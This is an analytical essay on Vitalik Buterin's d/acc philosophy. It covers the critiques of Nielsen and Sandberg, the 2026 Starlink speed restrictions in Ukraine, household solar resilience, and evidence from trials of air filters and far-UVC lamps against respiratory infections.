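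Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, argued that technology moves control to toolmakers even when the code is public. He can in principle modify his open-source browser, but in practice he is stuck with what he gets, like almost everyone else. He expected that a superintelligent AI able to rewrite the browser for him would return only some of the lost control, because few people are skilled at specifying exactly what they want. This is a strong argument against the hope that every user will become a toolmaker, but a weaker one against the more modest hope that a few outsiders will inspect the code and offer a different version if the owners abuse their position.

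Another addition is social technology, meaning methods and institutions that help people decide things together. Sandbrink and colleagues saw merit in a definition of technology that included "methods, techniques and institution design principles", but they developed their paper around a narrower one. Buterin makes social technology central, and his own work on funding public goods is an example. Nielsen thought Buterin understood this well but wanted him to emphasize it more. Nielsen counts voting and civil rights, both social technologies, among the largest advances people have ever made.

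Finally, Buterin addresses builders, whereas Bostrom wrote mostly about what states should do, and the Oxford paper is useful mainly to people who award grants or write rules. Sandberg gives a reason why an appeal to thousands of developers may work, though it can look weak beside a treaty. If 100 groups decide independently whether to start a project, and each has a 1 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. If the project is a cheap sensor for airborne viruses, one willing group may be enough, even if the other 99 misjudge its value.

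The same arithmetic explains why the appeal does so little to stop dangerous projects. If the project is a new plague, a 63 percent chance that somebody goes ahead is terrible, even though each group was 99 percent likely to refrain. Sandberg, in his work with Bostrom, calls this the unilateralist's curse, and he concludes that dealing with it requires better coordination and institutions.

### What he weakened or dropped

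Buterin admitted in 2025 that his first essay had no specific strategy to "slow down the bad" beyond vague appeals not to build risky superintelligence. Critics from AI safety persuaded him by arguing that people could build all the good defenses if they had half a century to prepare, but that strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. He responded with proposals for slowing AI in particular.

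Sandberg also concentrates on "positive" measures, which speed technologies up, partly because controls have a poor record and partly because researchers are excited by new funding but resist threats to the funding they have. However, he still includes slowing risky technologies in the approach.

Nielsen thinks this omission is the most serious. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. No vaccine or air filter helps against a sufficiently bad recipe, and he believes the only sensible policy is to avoid discovering it. He considers d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, and only a good start if they do. Nobody knows whether they exist. Anyone who thinks such a recipe even moderately likely has good reason to want some research slowed now, since nobody can take back a published recipe.

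Nielsen also thinks people are better at giving up dangerous technologies than they suppose, citing asbestos, DDT and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In each case, industry had or could find other ways to insulate buildings, kill insects or cool refrigerators, so governments could restrict the harmful products without giving up the benefits. Sandberg lists the replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals among his substitute technologies. People can often slow a technology because they have sped up its replacement, which is easy to miss when looking only for defenses.

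d/acc no longer treats substitutes and safety technology as separate classes. Buterin's offense-defense scale has no obvious place for a safer version of an offensive weapon. Sandberg's example of safety technology is the permissive action link, a lock that American engineers began adding to nuclear weapons in the 1960s so that nobody could use one without a code. The lock makes a bomb less likely to go off by accident or in the wrong hands, but it doesn't defend a city against one. Sandberg also reports that the military resented the locks and may have set the codes to zeros, which suggests that safety features work badly if people add them late.

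Dropping these classes matters less than whether people still consider safer designs and replacements. The line between safer designs and defensive technologies is also unclear, since Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic car alone, but one could just as well say that they modify it. Buterin still praises some safer designs and replacements, such as solar power and web browsers that confine a program to its own sandbox, but he has to describe them as defense or as good for other reasons.

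Buterin also gives less weight to the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom wanted superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help build defenses against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. (He allowed for an exception if nanotechnology helped people copy human minds into computers and reach superintelligence that way.) Sandberg gives the more familiar example of encryption. Quantum computers, once fully developed, will be able to break nearly all the codes in use today, so engineers are trying to install new codes first. A new code that arrives ten years late is as strong as one that arrives on time, but it can't protect messages already sent. Sandbrink and colleagues even considered calling their idea "responsible innovation sequencing".

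Suppose a weapon will arrive in 6 years and the defense against it in 10, leaving people exposed for 4 years. They can shorten this period by speeding up the defense, delaying the weapon, or doing some of both. Doubling the speed of all research would also help, cutting the period to 2 years, because the weapon would arrive in 3 years and the defense in 5. This resembles Bostrom's argument that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period. Distinguishing these cases requires considering the order in which technologies arrive, not only whether each one favors defense. Buterin does consider order to some extent. He wrote in 2025 that defenses must come fast enough to protect people in a world of superintelligent AI, which sets a deadline but not a full sequence.

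### Taking away one element at a time

In his 2025 essay, Buterin defends d/acc by asking what remains without each of its three elements. Without the emphasis on defense, it becomes a decentralized e/acc. Some people with this view label themselves d/acc and describe their focus as "OFFENSE", while others are more mildly enthusiastic about decentralized AI. Buterin objects that this approach risks catastrophe or the rise of a self-appointed protector, and that its supporters have no good answer if AI systems overpower humanity as a whole. Even if spreading AI among many owners stops one from ruling the rest, the AI systems could still rule them all.

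Without decentralization, defense is under central control. The freedom tag is an extreme example, but Buterin describes central control as a spectrum. He places food and vaccine developers who resist public scrutiny at the milder end, along with the habit of keeping designs secret that lets them do so. He also argues that compulsory distancing and vaccine mandates during the Covid pandemic caused a political backlash that may last for decades. A full comparison would weigh that backlash against the infections the rules prevented.

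Without acceleration, people try to protect themselves by slowing technology or shrinking the economy. Buterin repeats his view that delaying technology does enormous harm. He adds that unless a totalitarian government enforces a halt, whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing will get ahead of everyone who stopped. He grants that restraint can work for a while, citing European food, which he considers healthier than American food, and the success so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

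The cheating argument also applies to d/acc. If responsible developers decline to build offensive tools, a less scrupulous developer can get ahead by building them. Buterin could reply that good defenses make cheating less rewarding, so d/acc can still work with a few cheaters, unlike a general halt. This reply is good where defense is feasible, but it fails for Nielsen's recipes for ruin. The cheating argument has little force against Bostrom, who wanted to delay assemblers only until a defense existed and so needed the ban to hold for only a few years.

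Buterin shows that having any two of the elements without the third leaves a serious danger, which is a reason to want all three. He doesn't show that all three are possible together in every field, and engineered viruses may be an exception.

### Defensive without decentralized

The start-up investor Entrepreneur First uses the label def/acc for building defensive technology. The longer prefix leaves out the other meanings of Buterin's "d", so a company can fit the label without spreading power.

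Buterin wrote that minimizing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", which is one reason an investor might prefer the narrower label. Entrepreneur First backs people before they have a company and makes money if the company becomes valuable. Suppose one start-up detects intrusions on banks' networks and another sells virus sensors to governments. Both could make people safer, and both would probably be worth more if they kept their code secret and made it hard for customers to leave. But each would then hold a great deal of data about its customers and could cut them off. An investor who refused every such company would have much less defensive technology to fund, so the narrower label probably gets more of it built. Valuations and funding rounds are therefore not enough to judge whether the program serves Buterin's purpose. That also depends on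 whom each company protects and who can switch the protection off.

An example from Nielsen shows why that matters, though he was discussing defensive technology in general. He starts with a simple rule that a technology is offensive if one group can use it to kill people in another, and defensive if the group can use it to save lives. If a group withholds a vaccine from people who will die without it, the first part of the rule makes the vaccine look offensive, which Nielsen considers obviously wrong. He adds that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. He finds it clearer to ask "whose interest is this in?", though he admits this too is tricky, because people who spread falsehoods often believe they are doing others a favor.

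Buterin's later test works fairly well for the vaccine, which is far better at protecting than at destroying, since the deaths in Nielsen's example come from a decision to withhold it. But the harm then depends on who controls the vaccine, which we can't learn from the vaccine itself. The example is therefore more of a problem for def/acc than for d/acc, since nobody can withhold a vaccine if its recipe is public and several countries can make it. Public recipes don't remove the problem entirely, because a group could still withhold a rare ingredient or a machine.

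Another approach is to build the restriction into the tool. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a post that credits Buterin with first setting out def/acc, raises the possibility of technologies that work only when people use them for defense. An air filter meets this condition without any special design. For an anti-missile system, someone would have to define defensive use in advance and decide whether a given battle qualifies. Whoever did that would hold the kind of power that Buterin wants to spread among many people.

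### From survive to thrive

Buterin's 2023 chart covered the four domains of defense and had no natural place for tools that help people cooperate. In 2025 he added an axis that runs from "survive", for tools that protect people from attack, to "thrive", for tools that help them live better or decide more wisely. He had worried about shoehorning the program pol.is into defense, but it can now go near the "thrive" end. Community Notes is its counterpart for a more hostile setting.

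D/acc also aims to say what people should do with their safety, a question that defense leaves open. Buterin describes the goal as human agency. He wants people to be free from interference by other people, governments or machines, and to have the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives. He places this goal in a liberal tradition that includes John Stuart Mill's emphasis on education.

He argues that the two ends of the axis draw on much the same science. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs and related methods can protect patients' records and also let researchers use data that patients would otherwise refuse to share. Cheap imaging devices may help treat blood clots and cancers, and engineers could use them to connect brains to computers. Solar panels and batteries help the economy grow and keep electricity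 available in a crisis.

Some of the links are much more speculative. Researchers suspect that virus left in the body causes Long Covid, and there are signs that leftover virus may play a part in Alzheimer's disease. Buterin suggests that if the Alzheimer's connection is true, clearing such viruses might be the key to solving aging. Going from Alzheimer's to aging in general is a very large leap.

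The added axis has a practical benefit, because a device that hospitals buy every day is easier to pay for than one needed only in a pandemic. It also makes the chart less selective, since almost any useful technology helps somebody to thrive. The chart therefore still relies on defense and decentralization to exclude technologies. If protective science overlaps with beneficial science, it probably overlaps with dangerous science as well. For example, a better understanding of how viruses persist in the body could help someone design one.

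### What keeps builders to the criteria

A broadly sympathetic reader of the 2025 essay objected that d/acc depends on its followers building only what meets its criteria and giving social approval to others who do the same. The reader doubted that such a culture would still guide builders in 2200, since few ideas besides religions, markets and democracy have reproduced themselves for centuries. People will probably abandon the criteria if incentives favor other choices, so the reader would rather leave future generations with good incentives than with good advice.

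Social approval is an old part of this tradition. Bostrom wanted to change popular morality so that people who work on global safety get more credit than other philanthropists. Social approval can get people involved. In late 2024, a d/acc day at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, brought together people who work on biology, security and brain interfaces, and Buterin was pleased that they seemed truly interested in one another's work. But one well-attended event among friends shows little about what they will build when another project pays better.

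Clean energy is the best test so far, and it mostly supports the objection. Sandberg concludes from it that shared visions and a sense of importance are rarely strong enough on their own. Approval worked for solar power because, in Buterin's own account, public concern also moved companies and governments to pay for the research.

Safety is largely a public good, so Nielsen asked Buterin where the money for it would come from and exactly how d/acc would change the market to supply more of it. He observed that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Nielsen thought the small share that innovators keep means too few people will make the next vaccine, whereas Andreessen had treated it as good news for everyone else. But larger profits usually come from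 patents and secrecy, which Buterin wants to avoid, so the obvious way to reward defense works against decentralization.

Buterin's answer in 2025 was a better way to fund public goods. He conceded that quadratic funding easily becomes a popularity contest, which rewards the projects users see and leaves the software underlying them with nothing. His latest proposal, deep funding, asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. These questions are easier than judging total value, which people do badly. Buterin cites a famous study in which respondents offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Each juror answers a small random sample of the questions, and anyone may submit an AI model that fills in the rest. The final result is the weighted mix of models that best matches the jurors' answers.

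This could pay for open-source work that no company would fund, and a juror who answers only a few questions is hard to lobby. But jurors judge how much a project contributed to an outcome that somebody has to choose first. If the sponsors choose a popular trading application, the method will reward everyone who made it possible, whether or not their work protects people.

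## Physical defense: satellite internet and local power

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin calls resilient infrastructure the most underrated technology in physical defense, ahead of Israel's Iron Dome, Ukraine's air defenses and other anti-missile systems. He could be right even if missile defense is more important, because a government might already spend about the right amount on missile shields and far too little on spare generators.

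His main reason is that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blast and early radiation. He therefore wants tools that let people live, even comfortably, without long international supply chains, and he thinks such tools are unlikely to help an attacker. He would extend this to self-sufficient settlements on other planets, since even a failed attempt might teach people how to get by with less on Earth.

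### Famine after a nuclear war

In 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia published estimates of such a famine in *Nature Food*. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. The team used a climate model to estimate changes in light, temperature and rain, then used crop and fishery models to estimate how many calories each country would have if international food trade stopped.

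In the smallest war modeled, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. About 27 million people die directly, and about 255 million more starve by the end of the second year. In the largest, between the United States and Russia, about 360 million die directly and more than 5 billion starve. Hunger kills about 9 people for each direct death in the small war and about 15 in the large one.

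In these models, Buterin is right that most of the deaths come later, but his explanation fits the small war better than the large one. After the small war, the world's calorie production falls by only about 7 percent, so there would still be nearly enough food if it could reach people, and most of the famine comes from the halt in trade. After the large war, production falls by about 90 percent within a few years, so there would be far too little food to deliver even if supply chains still worked. The soot would also dim the sunlight that solar panels need. Stored food, and food that grows with little sun, would then do more good than a better local power supply.

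The amount of soot is in dispute. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires from a regional war and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to wash it out. If they are right, a regional war would do much less damage to harvests, and the danger would come mainly from wrecked ports, factories and trade, which is closer to what Buterin had in mind.

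### How Starlink works

Buterin's example of resilient infrastructure in use is Starlink, an internet service that Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX runs through thousands of satellites. He wrote in 2023 that it had been crucial in keeping Ukraine connected.

The satellites orbit about 550 kilometers up, whereas older communications satellites orbit at about 36,000. A flat dish on the ground follows one satellite across the sky and then switches to the next. The satellite sends the signal down to a ground station connected to the internet, or passes it by laser to other satellites until one is within reach of a station. A request and its reply make four trips between ground and orbit, or about 2,200 kilometers, which takes light about 7 milliseconds. Through a satellite at 36,000 kilometers, the same exchange takes nearly half a second. The short delay makes it practical to steer a drone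 by video.

The ground station can be in another country, so a user in a bombed town needs only a dish and some electricity. SpaceX turned on Starlink over Ukraine in the first days of the 2022 invasion, just after Russian hackers had disabled thousands of Ukrainian modems on Viasat's satellite network. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the service the lifeblood of Ukrainian battlefield communications. Units use it to talk to each other and, because it resists jamming, to fly long-range attack drones and large six-rotor drones that carry supplies to the front.

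Russia can't easily shut Starlink down by bombing it, but SpaceX can restrict it. Every dish has to connect through the company's network, so SpaceX can refuse service based on the account, the dish's location or how fast it is moving.

### Who limited it, and when

| Date | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Musk refused a request to switch on coverage near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet | Musk, by his own account |
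| October 2022 | News broke that SpaceX had warned the Pentagon it could not keep paying for the service; Musk dropped the threat within days | SpaceX |
| February 2023 | SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of the service to control drones | SpaceX |
| February 2025 | Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised a possible cut-off during talks over Ukraine's minerals; Musk denied it | US government, if the report is right |
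| 14 to 24 October 2026 | Connections failed on fast-moving drones | Disputed |
| From 12 November 2026 | Ukraine reported the same limit again; SpaceX blamed an outage | Disputed |

The best documented episode, in October 2026, involved Starshield, a more secure version of Starlink that SpaceX developed for governments. Overnight, and without warning Ukraine, someone stopped it from working above about 160 kilometers an hour. Ukraine's 7th Rapid Reaction Corps cancelled some missions. It also reported that connections dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometers an hour. At 120, a drone travels 330 to 670 meters in that time with nobody steering it.

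Some reports give the limit as 161 kilometers an hour, which is 100 miles an hour. Such a round number suggests a setting rather than a fault. Ukrainian President Zelenskyy also reported that the system worked at over 180 kilometers an hour in European Union countries, according to UNN's *SpaceX restricted Ukraine's access to satellite communications at the borders* (2026).

On 24 October the speed limit went back up to more than 400 kilometers an hour. Ravid (2026) wrote in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* that Zelenskyy saw the lower limit as retaliation by President Trump and Musk for his refusal to stop striking Russian oil refineries. The drones that hit those refineries don't use Starlink, which doesn't work inside Russia, so the lower limit didn't directly protect the refineries. If Zelenskyy was right about the motive, it was a way to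 pressure him.

Nobody has established who gave the order. Musk wrote on 14 October that the US government owned and controlled Starshield. Two days later Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon", and the Pentagon also denied ordering it. *Starlink works again at speeds over 161 km/h* cites a Reuters report that the order came from the White House, while UNN's *Starlink speed restrictions for Ukraine have likely been lifted* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Musk gave it personally. After service returned, Musk wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes and added, "That loophole was closed last week", as quoted in Mint's *Who ordered Starlink speed restrictions on Ukraine?*. His two statements are compatible if the first was about Starshield and the second about the commercial service. He has since disputed Zelenskyy's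 account of which service the limit affected.

Zelenskyy reported on 12 November that the limit was back along the front and over occupied territory. *Đảng Dân chủ Mỹ gửi 'tối hậu thư'* (Báo Mới, 2026), a Vietnamese report, says SpaceX reported an outage and denied any deliberate limit. It would be quite a coincidence for an outage to produce the same speed as the earlier limit, but nobody outside has published a technical record that would settle the question.

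By then more than 100 members of Congress had demanded an explanation. Jim Himes, the Democrat due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, warned Musk on 20 November that Congress might restrict funding for SpaceX systems. He said the committee can't fund government systems "that the government will not fully control" (Mollman, *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*, 2026). Two senators gave SpaceX until 30 November to answer their questions (IBTimes UK, *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown*, 2026). As of 24 November, Congress had not restricted any funding.

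### Protection on someone else's terms

Starlink does well as protection. It kept Ukraine connected after attacks on its cables, towers and power supply, and the army still depended on it more than four years into the war. But it also guides strike drones, so it doesn't clearly pass Buterin's later test that a tool should inherently protect better than it destroys. The speed limit shows how hard it is to separate the two uses from outside. Musk's stated complaint was about attacks, but Ravid reports that the restrictions also kept Ukraine from using drones to intercept Russian ones. Interceptors have to fly fast, so a speed limit stops them too.

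Starlink fails on decentralization. A country's ordinary telephone and internet networks have many owners and thousands of towers and cables, so they are easy to damage but hard for any one person to switch off. Starlink is harder to damage, but one person could switch it off. In October 2026 the Ukrainians could not tell whether to appeal to a company or a government, because both denied responsibility.

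Buterin has still continued to praise Starlink. Live Bitcoin News' *why vitalik says ethereum must build sanctuary tech now* (2026) describes a post of 3 March 2026 in which he listed it as a liberating technology alongside the messaging app Signal, Community Notes and AI models that people run on their own computers. Blockchain Commons, which develops open tools for digital identity, objected that a single corporation owns Starlink. It considers the service liberating now but not built to survive "the day whoever owns it changes their mind". The events of October fit that warning closely, whoever gave the order. *Vitalik Buterin defends Ethereum's neutrality amid calls for political engagement* presents his praise as support for having many alternatives, not for central control.

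Many alternatives would help, since a user with dishes on two networks can lose one and stay online. Zelenskyy said in October that Europe was developing its own satellite network. But each network needs hundreds or thousands of satellites, so there will probably only ever be a few, each controlled by a large company or a group of governments. Several owners who might refuse service are better than one, but users would still need permission from distant organizations, which falls short of d/acc's goal.

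### Power from the roof

Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he would like a "Starlink of electricity", with independent solar power in every home and village, and something similar for food and perhaps vaccines. He praised solar panels and batteries again in 2025. They fit his theory better than Starlink does because a household can own the whole system.

Solar panels alone often don't help in a blackout. Most rooftop systems feed the grid and shut off when it fails, so that they don't send current into lines that repair crews believe are dead. To keep its solar power running, a house needs equipment that can disconnect it from the grid, and usually a battery. When the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, ordinary rooftop systems shut off even though it was sunny, while homes with batteries and the equipment to disconnect could keep their power.

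Ukraine has the most urgent need for local power. Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukrainian power stations and substations since October 2022, and hospitals, schools and households there have been adding solar panels and batteries. A few thousand small systems are a much less worthwhile target than one large plant, because an expensive missile that could destroy a turbine hall would destroy only one rooftop system.

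McKibben's *Solar as Solidarity* gives a peacetime example from Jamaica, where about a tenth of the utility's customers still had no power almost three months after an outage began, and those with solar were the lucky ones. He quotes a friend's phrase, "solar as civil defense", and reckons that his own small system could run a flashlight, a radio, an internet router and a phone many times over. His evidence is anecdotal, but it shows that a very small supply covers what people need most in an emergency.

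Household solar covers less in winter. A Starlink dish draws very roughly 75 watts, or 1.8 kilowatt-hours a day. On a summer day with the equivalent of five hours of full sun, a 400-watt panel produces about 2 kilowatt-hours, just enough for the dish. In Kyiv in December, the equivalent is nearer one hour, so the same panel produces about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, less than a quarter of what the dish needs. Household solar can keep a Ukrainian family in touch through a winter blackout, but heating their home takes far more power than it can supply.

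The International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every stage of making solar panels, and in 2025 that it made over three quarters of all batteries. Relying on Chinese factories resembles relying on SpaceX, but a change to SpaceX's network can affect what Ukraine's army is able to do overnight, while an embargo would take effect far more slowly. If panels last 25 years and a country has installed them at a steady pace, it would lose about 4 percent of them each year under a total embargo, which leaves time to find another supplier or build a factory.

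That advantage disappears if the maker keeps a connection to the equipment. A solar system needs an inverter to convert the panels' current for household appliances, and many inverters are online so that the manufacturer can update them. Reuters reported in May 2025 that somebody in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November. An owner can avoid this by buying an inverter that works offline, but a satellite internet dish can't work without a connection.

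### Weapons

Buterin doesn't reject military technology outright. In 2023 he accepted that it was easy to see American arms as a force for good while Ukraine was using them to defend itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview he went further and gave a military example of defense winning. He pointed out that Ukraine, which has no real navy, had very cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine did this largely with missiles and small uncrewed boats full of explosives. He said that if such weapons made every island impossible to attack, maybe that would be good.

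He then said he distrusts the idea because someone might start building weapons in response to the war in Ukraine, with a particular view of who is right, and a year later "something completely different is happening in Gaza". Weapons, and the factories and companies that make them, outlast the cause they were built for. The builder can't know who will hold the weapons in five years or what that government will want. An explosive boat that keeps an invader's fleet away from a small country's ports could also help a larger country blockade those ports.

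This is a good reason for caution, but a state without weapons can't defend itself. Solar panels and satellite dishes help people endure a siege but don't stop the besieging army. Ukraine could lose villages even if it kept the power on in all of them. When people with scruples refuse to build weapons, they reduce their own country's supply but not the aggressor's. Switzerland, Buterin's favorite example of safety through terrain, has also kept an army and compulsory military service.

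Buterin's position still holds if he only means that weapons already attract plenty of money while sturdy infrastructure doesn't, which is a fair reading of "underrated". It's less convincing as advice to an engineer in Kyiv, because Ukraine may be short of both weapons and sturdy infrastructure.

Buterin's worry about central control also applies to the weapons that a threatened country buys. Krasnolutska's *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after disruptions to military ops* reports Zelenskyy's complaint that Washington was delaying Patriot interceptors, which Ukraine uses to protect its cities, and had several times failed to pass on warnings of ballistic missiles. A missile shield that depends on another government's deliveries and alerts has much the same weakness as Starlink. Ukraine has responded by making more of its own weapons, especially drones. This gives foreign suppliers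 less power over it, but it will come out of the war with a large arms industry looking for customers, the kind of legacy Buterin fears.

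## Biological defense: clean air and open-source vaccines

Filters, tests and vaccines are much harder to use against people than drones and satellite links, so they do well on Buterin's test for defensive tools. But biology may also be where attackers have the greatest advantage, because a single engineered virus could spread around the world.

### The plan

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin gives several reasons to expect more pandemics. Crowded cities and air travel spread germs faster, factory farms breed new strains of influenza, and better tools make it easier to engineer a virus. He proposes several layers of defense. Monitoring, such as sewage testing, would catch a new disease early. Filters, ventilation and far-ultraviolet lamps, which kill germs in the air while people are in the room, would slow its spread, and people could use cheap tests to find out whether they had it. Within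 a month of a pandemic's start, people around the world would have a vaccine or another preventive treatment. Local factories could make it from published instructions, and people could take it themselves as a nose spray.

In 2025, Buterin illustrated the plan with a short story set in 2042, about a virus that might have been five times worse than Covid. A day after scientists sequence it, a software update lets pocket testers recognize it from a single breath or 15 minutes of indoor air. Instructions for a vaccine are due within weeks. Most people do nothing and rely on the filtered air around them. About 60 percent wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, and two months later the virus is gone.

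Nobody in the story has to obey an order, and Buterin hopes that such defenses will replace "the sledgehammer of social compulsion". But somebody has to put the filters into schools, offices and trains. His model, the 19th-century movement that defeated cholera with clean water, relied heavily on central power. In London, a single public board built the great sewers with taxes that households had to pay. Clean air, like clean water, protects people without any effort on their part, but it is easier to provide locally because a school can filter one classroom without waiting for its city to lay pipes.

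### Balvi

Buterin set up a fund called Balvi to pay for this kind of work. Its money came from Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him a huge amount of it unasked. In 2021 he gave much of it to CryptoRelief, which the entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had started that April to help India through Covid. CryptoRelief later returned $100 million to Buterin to spend on riskier projects around the world.

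Balvi has paid for air filters in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, cheap molecular tests, research on Long Covid, and EPIWATCH, which scans public data for early signs of epidemics. It gave $15 million to UC San Diego for an institute that studies airborne germs, and $9.4 million to the University of Maryland for research on germicidal ultraviolet light. Its vaccine projects include PopVax, a company in Hyderabad, and RaDVaC, a group of scientists who publish vaccine recipes.

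Balvi requires the projects it funds to be open source. One man directs the fund, which is odd given that d/acc aims to spread power, but the open-source rule limits his control. If he stopped funding a filter design, anyone could still make the filter.

The rule suits filters and lamps better than some biological research. If a laboratory learned to predict which mutations would help a virus escape a vaccine, vaccine designers could use the method, but so could someone who wanted to make a worse virus. The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* describes a looser promise, that CryptoRelief would have projects open up as much of their research as is viable. That wording lets projects keep a dangerous result private, so it is probably the better rule for work on viruses themselves.

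### How the layers add up

The layers work together because their effects multiply. Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the average number of people each case infects. The outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If the number starts at R, clean air cuts transmission by a share a, and a share p of people follow a protocol that cuts the transmission they cause by a share c, then:

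new number = R × (1 − a) × (1 − p × c)

The values in the table are illustrative, not measurements. In this example, clean air halves transmission, 60 percent of people follow the protocol, and the protocol cuts their onward transmission by 60 percent.

| Measures in place | Mild case: each person infects 3 | Harder case: each person infects 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 |
| Clean air | 1.5 | 2.5 |
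| Clean air and the protocol | 0.96 | 1.6 |

In the mild case, the outbreak shrinks even though 40 percent of people ignore the protocol, so nobody has to be forced to follow it. In the harder case, the outbreak keeps growing. Even if everyone followed the protocol, the reproduction number would only fall to 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.

In the mild case, the outbreak also shrinks slowly. If each case infects 0.96 others, new infections take about 17 rounds to halve, or about 12 weeks if a round lasts five days. A thousand current cases would lead to about 24,000 more before the outbreak died out. Buterin's fictional pandemic disappears in two months, or about 12 rounds. To fall from 10,000 new cases a round to fewer than one in that time, each case would have to infect only about 0.46 others.

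The formula also assumes that clean air works wherever people infect each other. Suppose each person causes 3 infections, 1 at home and 2 elsewhere, and only public buildings have filters. If the filters halve the infections outside the home, each person still causes 2 infections, not the 1.5 that would result from halving all 3. The protocol lowers this to 1.28, which is still above 1, so the outbreak grows unless people also filter the air at home.

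### Trials of filtered air

The largest trial gives little reason to expect filters to halve transmission, at least as people have used them so far. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned English care homes to run HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles, in their shared rooms or to carry on as usual. Up to 16 residents in each home with filters also had one in their bedroom. In the 91 homes that finished, staff recorded the symptoms of 1,158 residents, made up of those with bedroom filters and their counterparts in the homes without filters.

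Residents had 0.99 respiratory infections per winter with filters and 1.04 without. After adjustment for differences between the homes, the estimated ratio of the two rates was 0.92, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.33. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a cut of about a third to an increase of a third, including no effect, but not easily with a halving.

The filters were fairly weak because the team had to balance cleaning power against noise and drafts. The bedroom units ran on their quietest setting and cleaned 60 cubic meters of air an hour. That is about 1.7 air changes an hour in a 36-cubic-meter bedroom, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends aiming for at least five. A stronger filter might do better, but people may switch off a loud one. Care workers also wash, dress and feed residents at close range, so a virus can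 pass between them before it reaches a filter.

Smaller trials found larger differences, but had too few participants to be sure of them. *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* describes a crossover trial in which 135 residents lived with and without a purifier in their rooms at different times. About 25 percent caught a respiratory infection with the purifier and 34 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* followed 38 students in two Swiss classes for seven weeks. Air cleaners cut airborne particles by 77 percent, and absences for respiratory infections fell from 22 to 13. The estimated risk of infection was 27 percent lower, but the uncertainty ranged from a 56 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase.

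The Swiss researchers also tested for viruses directly. They found them in 50 of 448 saliva samples from students but in only 2 of 105 air samples from the same rooms, which shows how far away the pocket tester still is.

In a randomized trial, air purifiers in 95 Italian classrooms cut pollution by 28 percent and absences by 11 percent, according to the 2026 review *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*. The trial had not yet been peer-reviewed, and children miss school for many reasons besides infection.

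A cut in transmission of about a quarter would be a generous reading of these results. At that level, instead of a half, the mild outbreak in the table would end up with a reproduction number of 1.44 and keep growing. But trials in single buildings may understate what filters could do if every building had them, since residents and students keep meeting people infected elsewhere. If filters everywhere cut transmission by only 8 percent, there would be about 57 percent fewer new cases after ten rounds of transmission. Nobody has yet tested citywide filtering.

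### Far-ultraviolet light

Lamps could clean air much faster than quiet filters. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet light can hurt eyes and skin, so installers usually aim it above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light (about 222 nanometers) damages viruses but barely gets past the outer layer of dead skin, so it can shine directly into occupied rooms. In one experiment, lamps about as strong as those in care-home trials reduced airborne bacteria as fast as 35 to 184 air changes an hour would.

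The evidence from people is much weaker. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 Danish care homes with 635 residents over six months. Ten carried on as usual, one had far-UVC lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in its common rooms and bedrooms. The lamps were not assigned at random. The home with lamps only in common rooms had 88 percent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. The home with more lamps had only 31 percent fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

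If the lamps had caused the drop, the home with more of them should have done at least as well. The home with the drop also had younger residents, and of the two homes with lamps, its staff were the only ones who cleaned the common rooms daily. Many of the infections the researchers counted, such as urinary tract infections, don't usually spread through the air. The paper's affiliations include UV Medico, which makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and say bias is a likely explanation for the odd pattern. They also cite a randomized trial of conventional ultraviolet light in common rooms, with a ratio of 0.91, almost the same as for the English filters.

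*Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes a trial that should provide better evidence. Researchers are randomly giving sections of care homes either far-ultraviolet lamps or identical-looking lamps that emit only visible light. Neither the residents nor the people counting infections should know which lamps a section has, and the researchers will compare infections over three years.

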